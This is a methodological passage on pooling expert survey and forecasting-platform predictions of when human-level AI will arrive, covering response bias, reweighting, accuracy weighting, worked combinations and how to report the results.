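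If each group gets a quarter of the weight, 47% of the answers in this invented example are 2040 or earlier. The median is then after 2040, perhaps by one year or by ten, depending on how many people chose round numbers such as 2045 and 2050. Calculating the median exactly requires the individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom have published.

Two smaller choices also affect their results. They counted people once for each group they belonged to, so the 170 responses may represent fewer than 170 people. They also left out anyone who ticked "never", which 7 people did for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Counting those 28 as very late answers would move the 90% date from the median for people who named a year to about their 60th percentile, which is later than 2075.

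For anyone redoing these calculations, the paper and the poll's results page on the PT-AI philosophy conference website are safer sources than AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. The AI Impacts summary gives the most-cited authors a 50% date of 2040 instead of 2050, apparently because someone repeated the row for all respondents combined.

### Experts, the public and returning respondents

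Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey had made its result too early. He put their question to AI researchers, robotics researchers and readers of a news article. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) used a 2019 survey to compare newly invited researchers with people who had already answered ESPAI in 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP compares experts, superforecasters and the public.

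| Survey | Group | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, early 2017 | 200 AI researchers | Machines can do most professions | 2061 |
| Walsh, early 2017 | 101 robotics researchers | Same | 2065 |
| Walsh, early 2017 | 548 readers | Same | 2039 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 newly invited researchers | Machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 49 returning researchers | Machines can do every task, and more cheaply | 2076 |
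| LEAP Wave 8, spring 2026 | Experts | AI succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| LEAP Wave 8, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | Same | 2028 |
| LEAP Wave 8, spring 2026 | Public | Same | 2037 |

Walsh's AI researchers expected human-level machines 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents did. The AGI group in the earlier survey accounts for less than half of that gap, because the other three groups averaged about 2049. Walsh also asked people to judge 70 occupations, one by one, before the question about human-level machines. This may have made the goal seem more distant, as with ESPAI's question about full automation of labor. His answer options jumped from 2050 to 2075, so the medians of 2061 and 2065 are interpolations, and the four-year difference between his two expert groups means little.

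The gap of more than twenty years between experts and readers is harder to dismiss, since everyone answered the same questionnaire. But these readers had followed a link to the survey from an article about a program that beat top poker players, so their answers don't show that the public generally expects human-level AI sooner. In LEAP the order is reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's date for eight-hour software tasks is seven years later than the experts', and according to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. An analyst who has only a poll of the public therefore can't convert it into an expert forecast by adding or subtracting a standard number of years.

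The forecasts of Zhang and colleagues' two groups differ by 16 years, but the groups also answered different questions. The returning researchers got the harder definition from 2016 so that their two answers would be comparable. A better comparison uses only that definition. In 2016, the researchers who later returned had a 50% date of 2062, compared with 2058 for all respondents that year, so they already expected HLMI slightly later. Only 14% of them had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't return.

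The same 49 people's forecast then moved from 2062 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant change overall. The shift was significant among people asked for probabilities in fixed years (p = 0.03), but not among those asked to name years (p = 0.86). With only 49 people, the 14-year shift is weak evidence that AI researchers had become more cautious.

### Region and venue

In several surveys, forecasts differ by where researchers studied. In ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people with an undergraduate education in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported timelines 49% shorter for researchers educated in Asia than for those educated in North America, but they seem to have read a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The coefficient of −0.47 means about 38% fewer years. They caution that the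 result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

A large difference between groups doesn't necessarily move the combined date much. People in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to answer ESPAI 2023. Suppose they made up 40% of the invitations and therefore about 34% of the responses. Weighting them back up to 40% would move the 50% date earlier by about 0.06 times the 11-year difference between groups, or eight months. This estimate treats people who live in Asia and people who studied there as the same group, which is only roughly true.

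The same arithmetic applies to ESPAI's move from two venues to six in 2023. Newcomers made up 42% of participants that year. If researchers from the original two conferences had kept their 2022 views, the newcomers would have had to expect HLMI about thirty years earlier than those researchers to produce the thirteen-year drop. But answers from the original conferences closely matched the full sample's where Grace and colleagues compared them. This is a good test because both sets of answers come from the same month and questionnaire, so only the venue differs.

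### People who don't answer

Let r be the response rate, which was about 15% for ESPAI in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The averaged curve for everyone on the list is

F(t) for everyone = r × F(t) for respondents + (1 − r) × F(t) for non-respondents

In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If every non-respondent would have said 0%, the figure for everyone invited would be 7.5%, and if they would all have said 100%, it would be 92.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but if non-respondents would have given probabilities just 10 percentage points lower in every year, the curve for everyone invited would be 8.5 points lower. Its 50% date would then fall between 2056 and 2065, depending on how quickly the published curve flattens after 2047. That shift of 9 to 18 years is several times the sampling error.

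The lower response rate in 2024 doesn't by itself make that round much worse. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys with over 20,000 invitations typically got around 10%. Bias is the difference between respondents and non-respondents multiplied by the non-respondents' share, which rose only from 85% to 90%. If the two groups differed by the same 10 percentage points in both rounds, the error in the curve would grow from 8.5 to 9 points.

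The direction of the bias is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. The one from the philosophy conference gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median, while the two from the group of most-cited authors came out 25 years earlier than theirs. Müller and Bostrom conclude that there is no support for a bias towards early dates, but three responses are too few to show much, and the 25 people who still didn't answer may be the ones who disagreed most.

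Organisers of a larger survey can run a similar check by comparing people who answered at once with people who answered only after the last reminder. If the late responders expect HLMI later than the early ones do, the people who never answered may well expect it even later.

### People who never get an invitation

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish less and less at the six venues ESPAI recruits from, so some of their researchers never receive an invitation to the survey.

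Company researchers who are invited also seem to answer less often. In 2023, people in industry responded at 61% of the average rate, and Zhang and colleagues' respondents in 2019 were more likely to be academics than the people who didn't respond. This shortage might still shift the median, even though Grace and colleagues found little relation between most traits and expected dates, because the "industry" category could hide differences between researchers who train the largest models and those who detect fraud at banks.

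Staff at the leading companies see unreleased systems, which could make their forecasts better informed. They also work among people who believe in rapid progress, and they own shares whose value depends on it. Their absence from ESPAI probably makes its dates later than those of the whole profession, but nobody has published a comparable survey of these researchers to show by how much.

### Reweighting the curves

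An analyst who knows which groups are over- and underrepresented can correct for the imbalance. Suppose 900 university researchers and 100 researchers at leading AI companies answer the same survey question. The correction takes five steps.

1. Choose the target population, meaning the people whose opinion the result should describe, and find each group's share of it. Here the analyst wants all researchers working on advanced AI and estimates that 60% are at universities and 40% at companies.
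2. Divide each group's target share by its share of the answers. Each university answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and each company answer gets 0.4/0.1, or 4.
3. Build a probability curve for each group by averaging its members' curves.
4. For each year, multiply each group's probability by its target share and add up the results.
5. Read off the year in which the new curve reaches 50%, along with any other points needed for the forecast interval.

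| By | University researchers | Company researchers | As answered (90% and 10%) | Reweighted (60% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 40% | 11% | 21% |
| 2035 | 21% | 65% | 25% | 39% |
| 2040 | 32% | 78% | 37% | 50% |
| 2045 | 42% | 85% | 46% | 59% |
| 2050 | 50% | 89% | 54% | 66% |
| 2060 | 62% | 93% | 65% | 74% |

Reweighting the population moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2040. A weighted average of the two groups' medians, 2050 and 2032, would have given 2043, three years too late. It also doesn't show the change in the early years, where the correction matters most. The chance of arrival by 2030 nearly doubles, from 11% to 21%.

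An analyst who prefers the median curve can use the weights from step 2 to take a weighted median of the individual curves in each year. When several traits are out of balance, such as region and employer, a common method is to adjust the weights to match the regional shares, then the employer shares, and repeat until both match. This works without knowing how many people in the population have each combination of traits.

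### Limits of the correction

The correction assumes that the company researchers who answered resemble those who didn't. If the 100 who answered were mostly people who enjoy speculating about the future, multiplying their weight by four makes the result worse. Public records can't reveal this kind of difference, which also limits ESPAI's checks on non-respondents.

Large weights also reduce the amount of information a survey provides. In the example, the 1,000 weighted answers provide about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones, before accounting for errors that respondents share. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers had come from companies, each would need a weight of 40. The whole survey would then provide about as much information as 60 equally weighted answers, and two or three unusual respondents could move the median by years.

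Dividing the sample by several traits quickly creates tiny groups. Splitting the 774 people who answered ESPAI's FAOL question in 2023 by four regions, two kinds of employer and three levels of seniority gives 24 groups with an average of 32 people, and some would have only a handful. Merging small groups, or setting a maximum weight of perhaps 4 or 5, keeps individuals from dominating the result but corrects only part of the imbalance.

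The median also depends on the choice of population, which no calculation can settle. Müller and Bostrom surveyed conference participants, members of a national association and highly cited authors. ESPAI surveys recent authors at six venues. According to Playtech, the Cybernews poll of October 2026 also accepted researchers who had only contributed to preprints. Each is a defensible definition of an AI expert. In the invented example, companies' 40% share of the population was a guess. If their share were 20%, the 50% date would be 2045.

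An analyst should therefore name the target population and give the date with and without the correction. For ESPAI, region is the only trait with a clear published association with HLMI dates, and correcting for it changes the date little. Correcting for the missing company researchers might change it much more, but there is no usable group of their answers to reweight. Until someone surveys them, it is better to leave the published curve as it is and state whom it omits.

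### Weights based on accuracy

So far the weights have depended on each group's size, which is the right basis for describing a population's opinion. Someone who wants to forecast when human-level AI will arrive might prefer to give more weight to people whose past forecasts were right.

The best-known way to do this is Roger Cooke's classical model. Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't know them. For each question, an expert states a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point, which divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into these ranges, respectively.

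Let p be these expected shares, s the shares actually observed, and N the number of questions. The analyst calculates

D = sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s/p)

and compares 2ND with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight at all.

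Suppose two experts answer ten questions. One true answer falls below the first expert's 5% point, one falls above her 95% point, and the other eight split evenly around her median. Her accuracy score is 0.83. Three true answers fall below the second expert's 5% point and three above his 95% point, so his score is 0.002. Even if his information score were twice hers, she would get more than 200 times his weight.

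A few answers can change the score a lot. If two of the second expert's six misses had fallen inside his intervals, one on each side, his score would have been 0.10, more than fifty times higher. Ten questions are enough to detect gross overconfidence but not to rank experts who are all reasonably good.

### What the resolved AI questions show

The natural way to test calibration on human-level AI is with benchmarks and milestones that are close enough to check. Zhang and colleagues scored the milestones from ESPAI's 2016 round. The 2016 forecasts implied that 3.9 of them would arrive by the start of 2022, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7, and 2 arrived. Forecasts from their own 2019 respondents implied 1.65, and 1 arrived. Both expected numbers were somewhat too high, but the differences were well within what chance would allow.

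The two milestones that were reached came earlier than expected. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033. Google DeepMind announced a system that did so in March 2020. The 2019 respondents, surveyed only five or six months before that announcement, still put the date at 2024. AI was forecast to beat the best poker players by mid-2021, and it did so in July 2019.

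These two don't show that the researchers were too pessimistic, because only milestones reached by 2022 had an arrival date to compare, and any with a later 50% date were bound to look early. The opposite error appears among the milestones that hadn't arrived. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but no system had done it when Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. The count of arrivals may also be too low, because the 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, while the scoring counted only public achievements. Zhang and colleagues note that language models might already have met some of the targets, such as writing a good history essay, if anyone had tested them.

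More recent results are clearer and favor experts over superforecasters. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both groups forecast AI's scores on three benchmarks and whether it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that, across the four questions, the experts had given an average probability of about 25% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters about 10%. For the gold medal, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

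LEAP's panelists have made similar errors. They forecast that AI would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and AI systems have already reached 33%. In Wave 8, they forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's result for Mythos, 3 hours and 6 minutes, exceeded the public's median before the survey closed. The other two medians imply less than half an hour of further progress by the end of the year.

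### From benchmarks to arrival dates

The tournament's results could justify very different weights, depending on how independent its questions were. The experts gave the outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A standard Bayesian rule multiplies each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. Starting from equal weights, one such question raises the experts' share to 71%, and four independent questions would raise it to more than 97%. The tournament's four questions were far from independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models decided all of them. Cooke's accuracy score also assumes independent questions, so ten AI benchmarks from a single year may amount to only two or three independent tests.

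Accurate benchmark forecasts may also be of little help in predicting arrival dates. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between how soon their respondents expected the milestones and how soon they expected human-level AI (p = 0.70 in one model and 0.79 in another). Each person forecast only three milestones, so the study could easily have missed a weak relation. If there is no relation, favouring people who forecast milestones well would not systematically move the combined date.

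Two researchers can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because they disagree about what benchmarks leave out. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods are enough, and 26% thought they might be. A researcher who thinks a breakthrough is needed can expect AI to saturate every current benchmark by 2028 but not reach human level until 2070. Benchmark results from the next year or two couldn't show whether the 2070 forecast is wrong.

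Forecasters' track records also go out of date. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the tournament's AI questions, but in LEAP they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts do. Weighting them by their 2022 forecasts would penalise them for a caution they no longer show, at least on this question.

For these reasons, an analyst combining arrival dates should not give any of these groups extra weight for accuracy. The weights given to LEAP's two groups hardly matter, because their conditional medians are 2050 and 2047. Raising the experts' share from 50% to 97% would move an average of the two by less than a year and a half. No weighting can correct an error that both groups make in the same direction, as both did in the tournament. Such errors are a reason to question the early part of the combined curve rather than to reweight the groups.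 If LEAP's forecasts for 2026 are already too low, its probabilities for the next few years deserve less trust, and an analyst can show how raising them changes the result.

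## A worked combination of a survey, a panel and a platform

The calculation below combines ESPAI's HLMI curve, the AGI forecast of LEAP's experts, and Metaculus's "first general AI system" question. It is only an illustration, because the three forecasts are about different events. HLMI includes physical work, LEAP's AGI excludes it but has to convince most of the panel, and Metaculus's system has to pass a fixed list of tests. The combined date is therefore for something like human-level AI, and there is no single definition to check it against.

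### The three curves

| Pool | Date of answers | Points on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047, 80% by 2110 |
| LEAP experts, after conversion | April and May 2026 | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2099 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | 30 October 2025 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2033, 75% by 2045 |

The ESPAI row uses the 2023 round because Portfolio gives only the 50% dates for 2024. The Metaculus row uses the newest reading with all three quartiles and rounds each date to its calendar year. Later readings differ little. For February 2026, 80,000 Hours reports a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and the July median was October 2032.

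Between two published points, the calculation uses a straight line. The year 2040 is 9 of the 16 years from ESPAI's 20% point to its 50% point, so its probability for that year is

20% + (9/16) × 30% = 36.9%

The calculation uses bounds outside the range of the published points, where it can't interpolate. LEAP's curve is at 20% in 2039, so it must be between 0% and 20% in 2030. Metaculus's curve is at 75% in 2045 and can't fall afterwards. In summer 2025, the Metaculus forecast put about a 1.5% probability on dates after 2200. If that share still holds, the curve stays below about 98.5% this century.

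| By | ESPAI | LEAP | Metaculus | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 0–20% | 35% | 18–24% |
| 2035 | 28% | 0–20% | 54% | 27–34% |
| 2040 | 37% | 22% | 65% | 41% |
| 2050 | 51% | 40% | 75–98.5% | 55–63% |
| 2060 | 56% | 53% | 75–98.5% | 62–69% |
| 2100 | 75% | 80% | 75–98.5% | 77–85% |

Averaging the three pools shrinks the bounds from any one of them to a third of their width. LEAP is missing early points, which leaves a range of 20 percentage points between the bounds on its 2030 value, but a range of less than 7 points in the combined curve.

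### Reading off the median and the middle half

The combined curve crosses 50% between 2044 and 2045:

- 2044: (44.4% + 29.1% + 72.9%) / 3 = 48.8%
- 2045: (46.3% + 30.9% + 75.0%) / 3 = 50.7%

The median is therefore 2045. All three curves have published points on both sides of 2044, so this date doesn't depend on any of the bounds.

The ends of the middle 50% depend on the values assumed for LEAP and Metaculus. The range starts when the combined curve reaches 25%, which requires the three probabilities to add up to 75%. That happens in 2030 if LEAP contributes its maximum of 20%, and in 2033 if it contributes nothing. The range ends when the curve reaches 75%, which happens in 2072 if Metaculus is at 98.5% by then, and in about 2095 if it is still at 75%.

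An analyst could replace the bounds with single dates by assuming a shape for each missing part. Straight lines from zero in 2026 for LEAP and to 98.5% in 2200 for Metaculus would give 2032 to 2088, but the added precision would come entirely from those two assumptions. It would be better to read the missing Metaculus values from the cumulative view on the question page and ask the Forecasting Research Institute for the individual answers.

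### What happens when each choice changes

The next table changes one choice at a time. All medians are rounded to the nearest year.

| Change to the calculation | Combined median |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Weights by effective size, r = 0.1 | 2045 |
| Averaging years | 2046 |
| Weights by head count | 2040 or 2041 |
| Weights by head count, with Metaculus counted as 160 people | 2045–2047 |
| Leave out ESPAI | 2043 |
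| Leave out LEAP | 2040 |
| Leave out Metaculus | 2055 |
| Use ESPAI's FAOL curve | 2047–2059 |
| Use ESPAI's 2024 date for HLMI | 2042 or 2043 |
| Use LEAP's dates without conversion | 2043 |
| Remove probability from years already past | 2045–2049 |

Leaving out Metaculus moves the date by ten years, the largest effect that the published figures establish. Replacing HLMI with FAOL could move it further, by up to fourteen years. Changing either the weights or the combining rule moves it by no more than five years.

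The effect of leaving out a pool depends on how far its probability for 2045 is from 50%. ESPAI's is 46%, so the average of the other two pools reaches 50% at almost the same time without it. Metaculus's is 75%, so leaving it out lowers the average for 2045 to 39%. The average then takes another ten years to reach 50% because ESPAI's probability rises by only half a percentage point a year after 2047.

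#### Weights

The effective sizes are 9.9 for ESPAI, between 9.2 and 9.7 for LEAP, and 9.5 for Metaculus. Each pool therefore gets close to a third of the weight, which is why the median doesn't change.

LEAP's head count is missing, so to weight the sources by head count, the table uses assumed values of 100 and 300. With 1,714 people for ESPAI and 1,800 for Metaculus, LEAP's share of the weight is between 3% and 8%, so the result is almost the same as leaving LEAP out.

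Counting Metaculus as 160 people, to allow for its recency weights, gives ESPAI roughly four fifths of the weight and moves the date about six years later. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 ESPAI, but the HLMI curve is based on 1,714. Using the larger number by mistake, which is easy to do, moves the median to 2041 or 2042. The phrase "weighted by sample size" on its own could therefore mean any of several calculations, with results from 2040 to 2047.

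#### The combining rule

Averaging years gives these quartiles:

- 25%: (2033.7 + 2041.8 + 2028) / 3 ≈ 2034.5
- 50%: (2047 + 2057.5 + 2033) / 3 ≈ 2045.8
- 75%: (2099.5 + 2090.5 + 2045) / 3 ≈ 2078.3

The median hardly changes, but the middle 50% now spans about 44 years. Averaging probabilities gives a span of 56 years when straight lines fill in the missing parts. Averaging years needs no bounds here because all three pools have a date for each quartile.

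#### The event

The FAOL curve reaches 10% in 2037, 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2116. If this curve replaces the HLMI curve, the combined median falls after 2045, where Metaculus's curve is known only within bounds. The median could be as early as 2047 only if Metaculus's probability jumped from 75% to 98.5% almost at once. If Metaculus's curve rises after 2045 no faster than its average rate from 2033 to 2045, the range for the combined median narrows to 2051–2059.

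Replacing HLMI with FAOL moves ESPAI's own 50% date 69 years later, but it moves the combined 50% date by at most fourteen years because ESPAI has only a third of the weight. The combined date can therefore make a large difference between the answers to the two questions look like moderate uncertainty, which is another reason to print both ESPAI dates. The later part of the combined curve shifts more, and with FAOL it doesn't reach 75% until after 2100.

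#### Newer answers and years already past

A forecast for practical use should replace ESPAI's 2023 curve with the 2024 result. Only one point on the 2024 curve is available, 50% by 2042, but it is enough to place the combined median between 2042 and about 2043.5. In 2042, LEAP is at 25% and Metaculus at 69%, so the three sources average 48% and the median must be later. After 2042, ESPAI is at 50% or above, and LEAP and Metaculus average 50% by about 2043.5, so the combined median can't be later than that, whatever the shape of the 2024 curve.

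Correcting for the years already past requires each forecast's cumulative probability by October 2026, but neither ESPAI nor Metaculus has a published figure for that month. The probability must be below 10% for ESPAI and below 25% for Metaculus. Removing the full 10% and 25% would move the median to 2049. If the probability had built up evenly from the date of each forecast, the median would be about 2046.

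Skipping the LEAP conversion moves the median by only about a year, because LEAP has a third of the weight and the error is small in the 2040s. The late end of the middle 50% moves much more, from 2072–2095 to 2062–2079. Someone who checks only the median could therefore miss the mistake.

### Resampling pools and respondents

A two-level bootstrap is meant to put an interval around the combined median that allows for both sources of chance, the respondents who happened to answer and the pools that happened to exist. It works as follows:

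1. Draw three pools at random from the three available ones, allowing repeats.
2. For each pool drawn, draw as many respondents as it has, again allowing repeats. If the same pool came up twice, do this separately each time.
3. Rebuild each pool's curve from its new respondents, average the three curves, and note the year in which the average reaches 50%.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and keep the range that holds the middle 95% of these years.

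The second step requires individual answers from every pool. AI Impacts has released them for ESPAI 2023, but published quantiles cannot replace individual answers from LEAP or Metaculus. An analyst would also have to repeat each pool's aggregation method on every resample, including the recency weights for Metaculus and the medians for LEAP.

Resampling only the respondents would give a very narrow interval. Suppose LEAP has 200 experts, Metaculus has the equivalent of 160 forecasters, and individual probabilities for 2045 have a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points in both, as they do in ESPAI. The combined probability for 2045 then has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Because the combined curve rises by 1.9 points a year, the 95% sampling interval extends a little over a year on each side of the median.

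Resampling the pools makes the interval far wider. There are only three pools, so every possible draw can be listed. The table lists these draws, with the respondents in each pool left unchanged.

| Pools drawn | Chance | Combined median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus three times | 1/27 | 2033 |
| Metaculus twice, ESPAI once | 3/27 | 2037 |
| Metaculus twice, LEAP once | 3/27 | 2040 |
| ESPAI twice, Metaculus once | 3/27 | 2042 |
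| Each pool once | 6/27 | 2045 |
| LEAP twice, Metaculus once | 3/27 | 2045–2049 |
| ESPAI three times | 1/27 | 2047 |
| ESPAI twice, LEAP once | 3/27 | 2053 |
| LEAP twice, ESPAI once | 3/27 | 2056 |
| LEAP three times | 1/27 | 2057 or 2058 |

A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the resamples at each end. A resample has a 3.7% chance of drawing Metaculus all three times and the same chance of drawing LEAP all three times, so the interval includes both results. It therefore runs from Metaculus's median to LEAP's, 2033 to 2057 or 2058, which are just the earliest and latest of the three dates that went in.

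The method also can't produce a date outside that range, although a fourth pool easily could. Staff at the leading AI companies might give a median before 2033. Resampling understates the variation inside the range too. With k pools, the variance of a resampled average is on average (k − 1)/k of its correct value. For three pools that is 2/3, which makes the standard deviation about 18% too small.

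A standard interval based on Student's t distribution allows for the small number of pools. The three medians have a mean of about 2046 and a standard deviation of 12.3 years, so the standard error is 12.3/√3, or 7.1 years. For three pools the multiplier is 4.3, and the 95% interval runs from 2015 to 2076. The interval starts before any of these forecasts were made, which suggests that three pools provide little information about the wider set of pools that could have been assembled.

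Even this interval treats the three forecasts as a random sample, but they are the ones with enough published detail. It is better to list the three medians and leave out the interval for the average pool.

### A template for reporting the result

Adamczewski recommends that even a very short summary give two points on the curve instead of the median alone, so that readers can see the forecast is a probability distribution. For the three-pool example, the summary could be "a 41% chance by 2040 and between 77% and 85% by 2100". A fuller report needs the following entries.

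| Entry | For the example |
|---|---|
| Event | Three versions of human-level AI: HLMI, most LEAP panelists agreeing that AGI exists, and Metaculus's list of tests |
| Dates | Answers from October 2023, October 2025, and April to May 2026; combined in October 2026 |
| Pools | ESPAI (1,714 answers); LEAP experts (number not stated); Metaculus (about 1,800 forecasters, equivalent to about 160) |
| Weights | One third each |
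| Rule | Averaging probabilities, with straight lines between published points and bounds elsewhere |
| Median | 2045 |
| Forecast interval | Middle 50% from 2030–2033 to 2072–2095 |
| Disagreement between pools | Medians of 2033, 2047, and 2057 or 2058; chances by 2045 of 75%, 46% and 31% |
| Sensitivity range | Medians from 2040 to 2055, or up to 2059 with FAOL |

The sensitivity range needs its own entry because it shows how far the median moves when the analyst makes other defensible choices, not how uncertain the forecasters are about the date. If it were merged with the forecast interval, readers couldn't tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

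The entry for disagreement should include probabilities for a specific year as well as medians. For 2045, the variance between the three pools' probabilities makes up about 13% of the total uncertainty, P(1 − P). Most of the rest is uncertainty within the pools, including disagreement among ESPAI's respondents. Agreement between the pools would therefore have narrowed the forecast much less than you would expect from the 25-year gap between their medians.

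An analyst who also gives a sampling interval should label it with what was resampled, such as "respondents only" or "pools and respondents". In this example, the first interval is about three years wide and the second is about 25 years wide.

### Epoch's combination of forecasts from 2022 and 2023

A few analysts have published combined forecasts, which are now mostly of historical interest. Epoch AI collected ten forecasts of transformative or general AI in its literature review. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how trustworthy they found it, and Epoch averaged their weights.

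It split the forecasts into two lists. Five came from explicit models, such as Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI. The other five were judgments from ESPAI 2022, Metaculus, Samotsvety (a team of successful forecasters), and Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who each gave a personal forecast.

| List | Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
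|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Averaging probabilities | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Judgments | Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

Epoch had a reason for using different rules. Each model starts from its own assumptions, so the overall probability is a sum over the models:

P(arrival) = Σ P(assumptions of model i) × P(arrival if those assumptions hold)

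If the staff's weights are treated as the probabilities that each set of assumptions is true, this is the same as averaging probabilities. It is strictly valid only if exactly one of the five sets is true, and the weights assign no probability to all five being wrong. For the judgments, Epoch reasoned that each forecaster had already considered everything they knew, so the task was to pool their information, which favours the geometric mean of odds.

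The choice of weights strongly affected the combined forecast from the models. One staff member gave biological anchors 83% of the weight, while another gave it 14%. Applying each person's weights to the probabilities in Epoch's table gives a combined probability of 16% to 41% by 2050. For the judgments, the range is narrower, at 54% to 59%, because those forecasts were closer together. Epoch warned that the combined dates for the models were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method.

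Recalculating the combined forecast from the same table, changing only the weights or only the rule, shows the effect of each. In the last row, ESPAI counts as 738 people, Metaculus as 314, Samotsvety as eight, and Cotra and Karnofsky as one each.

| Weights | Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff weights (published) | Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| Staff weights | Averaging probabilities | 24% | 57% | 85% |
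| Equal weights | Averaging probabilities | 22% | 53% | 82% |
| Head counts | Averaging probabilities | 17% | 47% | 77% |

The rule made little difference here, less than the staff's trust in particular forecasters did. The staff gave Samotsvety 40% of the weight and ESPAI 8%, so each Samotsvety member counted about 460 times as much as each surveyed researcher. Counting every person once would give ESPAI 69% of the weight and move the 50% date from 2045 to some point after 2050.

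Curve fitting affected the early years of Karnofsky's forecast. He had given a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted a gamma curve to the two later points and ignored the first. The fitted curve gives 10% by 2024 and 24% by 2030, much earlier than most readers would guess from his words. Epoch says it expects the curve to miss important aspects of his beliefs. His forecast had only 12% of the weight in the combination, so reducing his probability for 2030 from 24% to 10% would lower the average by less than 2 percentage points.

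Epoch's row for Samotsvety is also a combination. It pools curves fitted to each of the eight members' forecasts, using the geometric mean of odds, and gives 10% by 2024, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2104. Atkinson posted the same dates from his gamma fits, so his result pools eight like-minded forecasters rather than the whole literature review. That explains much of why it takes only 80 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 119 years for ESPAI's 2022 curve.

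Epoch's judgments and the three-pool example coincidentally have the same median, 2045. Since Epoch made its judgments, ESPAI's date has moved from 2059 to 2047 and Metaculus's from 2039 to 2033. The three-pool example still isn't earlier, because it replaces Samotsvety and the two individuals with LEAP's experts, whose median is in the late 2050s.

### Keeping the groups apart

80,000 Hours reviews forecasts from five groups without calculating a combined date. Its table gives the year by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI: 2026 for the leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published researchers, and 2047 for the superforecasters of 2022. The table also lists each group's strengths and weaknesses. For example, company leaders see new systems early but have an incentive to exaggerate.

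The review's author gives all the groups some weight and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer. The mean of the five dates is 2032. Without the superforecasters, whose forecasts predate ChatGPT, it is 2028 or 2029. The verbal conclusion is compatible with either mean, so it avoids false precision, but it doesn't give readers a probability they can use for planning.

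Separate entries also make old figures easier to spot. The Metaculus date in the table is from January 2025, while the text of the same review gives 2029 as the date for February 2026. In a published average, that two-year difference would have shifted the result by about five months, and readers could not have traced the cause.

The author also argues that an average can be the wrong summary when a minority expects something dangerous. If 30% of experts thought an aeroplane would explode and 70% thought it wouldn't, passengers would be unwise to board because the experts disagreed. For such decisions, the probability of early arrival matters more than the median. In the three-pool example, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 18–24% with Metaculus and 9–19% without it.
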